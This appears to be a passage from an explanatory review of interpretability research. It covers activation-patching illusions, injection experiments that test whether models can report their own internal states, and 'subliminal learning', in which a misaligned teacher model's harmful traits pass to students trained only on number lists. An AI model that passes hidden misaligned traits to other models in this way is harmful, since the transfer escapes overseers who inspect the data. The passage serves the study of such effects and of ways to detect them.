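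Removing the sum would mislead her too. If she sets it to zero and keeps the difference at 3, the activations are 1.5, −1.5 and 3, and the output falls to zero. To find the mistake, she can swap only the second neuron, leaving out the first because it can't affect the output. The second neuron is zero on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. In a layer that earlier work had not counted as important for the task, swaps along one direction changed which name the model chose. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect later layers.

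Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop the search method, replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can include even intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions in their experiments came from how they had trained and evaluated the search. The first objection is a good reason not to reject every direction that contains an unused part. But it doesn't justify the explanation of the three-neuron network, where the swaps work only through a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

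Later work has moved towards checking how unnatural an intervention is. In 2025 Satchel Grant and colleagues showed that common interventions often push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect behaviour, while others activate hidden pathways. In the three-neuron network, a researcher could notice that the second neuron had an activation of 1, although its activation is 0 on every real input.

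Switching off a component may also lead researchers to the opposite mistake of underestimating its importance. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers switch off some attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Neuroscientists have dealt with a related problem in mice by comparing several interventions. The activity that prepares a movement recovers after experimenters briefly silence one side of a motor area, but not after they silence both, which suggests that each side can restore the other.

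A researcher who only wants to make a model more honest may not care whether her vector works through a dormant pathway, as long as she tests the results widely. But if she wants to use the same vector to detect dishonesty, the activity along it has to vary when the model is actually dishonest, and a dormant pathway is always inactive.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Language models answer questions about themselves fluently, but they could have learned to do so from human writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; results first appeared in 2025), Lindsey changed a model's internal state to test whether its answers depend on that state.

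Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, made a steering vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when someone asked about the word and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it made sense, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

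Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. Injecting the same vectors did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. It usually reported nothing when injections were weak, and when they were strong it wrote about the concept instead of reporting it, or produced garbled text.

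Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that such reports can depend on internal states and still be wrong. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. If he also injected "bread" into the activations before that point, the model tended to say it had meant the word, although he had put it there.

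In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent trials and the Llama model in 32 per cent. Neither reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", regardless of which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

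They also used stricter controls. When they injected a concept and asked Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, it said yes in 29 per cent of trials at one of the better settings. It said yes more often at that setting when asked about injected thoughts, so it still seems to detect some injections. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had, which suggests that its answers there were not based on detecting anything in itself.

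*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that models also have information about the content. It measured the probabilities that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave to nine possible concepts, and found that they carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one the experimenters had injected. Perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely even if the model doesn't recognise the concept, so these probabilities don't clearly show whether the model recognised it or was merely pushed to say it.

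*Latent Introspection* also found that the sign of an injection was clear in the middle layers but became weaker before the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a circuit that could produce the answers in Gemma, an open model. When an injection disturbs the activations, some features become more active and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". Without the later stages of training, which teach a model to act as an assistant, Gemma could not tell injections from controls and often claimed to notice something in both.

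That later training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and perhaps to deny having thoughts. The researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. At one injection strength, the model then detected 63.8 per cent of injections, up from 10.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. If half the trials include an injection, the model's yes-or-no answer gives about 0.28 bits of information about whether a trial included one, out of a possible 1, compared with 0.06 bits before the removal. The information was apparently already in the network before the removal, but little of it reached the answer.

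These reports could be useful for diagnosis, but a "yes" is currently much stronger evidence than a "no". If half the trials include an injection, and a model detects one injection in five with no false alarms, a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent. Injections are also artificial, so a model that detects them may still be unable to report an ordinary internal state, such as an intention to mislead. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity. A model that only reacts to irregularities would miss anything that is normal for it, including a bad habit it learned in training.

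### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's traits can also affect other models trained on its output. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

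Harmful traits passed between models in the same way. One teacher had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions. Students trained on numbers from normal teachers almost never did.

The description "lists of numbers" fits both the owl lists and ordinary ones, yet training on them produces different students, so the description omits something that affects the result. The lists probably don't contain a code that any reader could learn to recognise, because the effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Showing the lists to a student in its prompt, without training on them, also had no effect.

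A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its output on a number task is a + b, its liking for owls is a, and both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. Raising the teacher's a to 1 makes it like owls and also raises its output on the number task to 1. The student then trains to match that output. Its two weights contribute equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student's liking for owls is then 0.5, although it has seen only numbers. If its liking for owls depended on a third weight instead, the same training would not change that liking.

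Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this is towards the teacher, we multiply it by d:

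d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the direction in which the teacher changed, whatever the data is about. The proof covers one small step in which the student is trained on the teacher's exact outputs. In practice, students are trained for many steps on text sampled from those outputs, so the proof makes the experimental results less surprising but doesn't guarantee them.

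The effect also seems fairly easy to disrupt. Later in 2025 Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that it depends mainly on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of the training mostly stopped the transfer, and rewording the prompts often did too.

A developer can't rely on reading the data to catch a trait that spreads this way. She can record which model produced the data, and avoid training a student on the output of a misbehaving model that shares its starting point. She can also test the student afterwards, or measure whether its activations have moved along the persona vector for a trait she is worried about.
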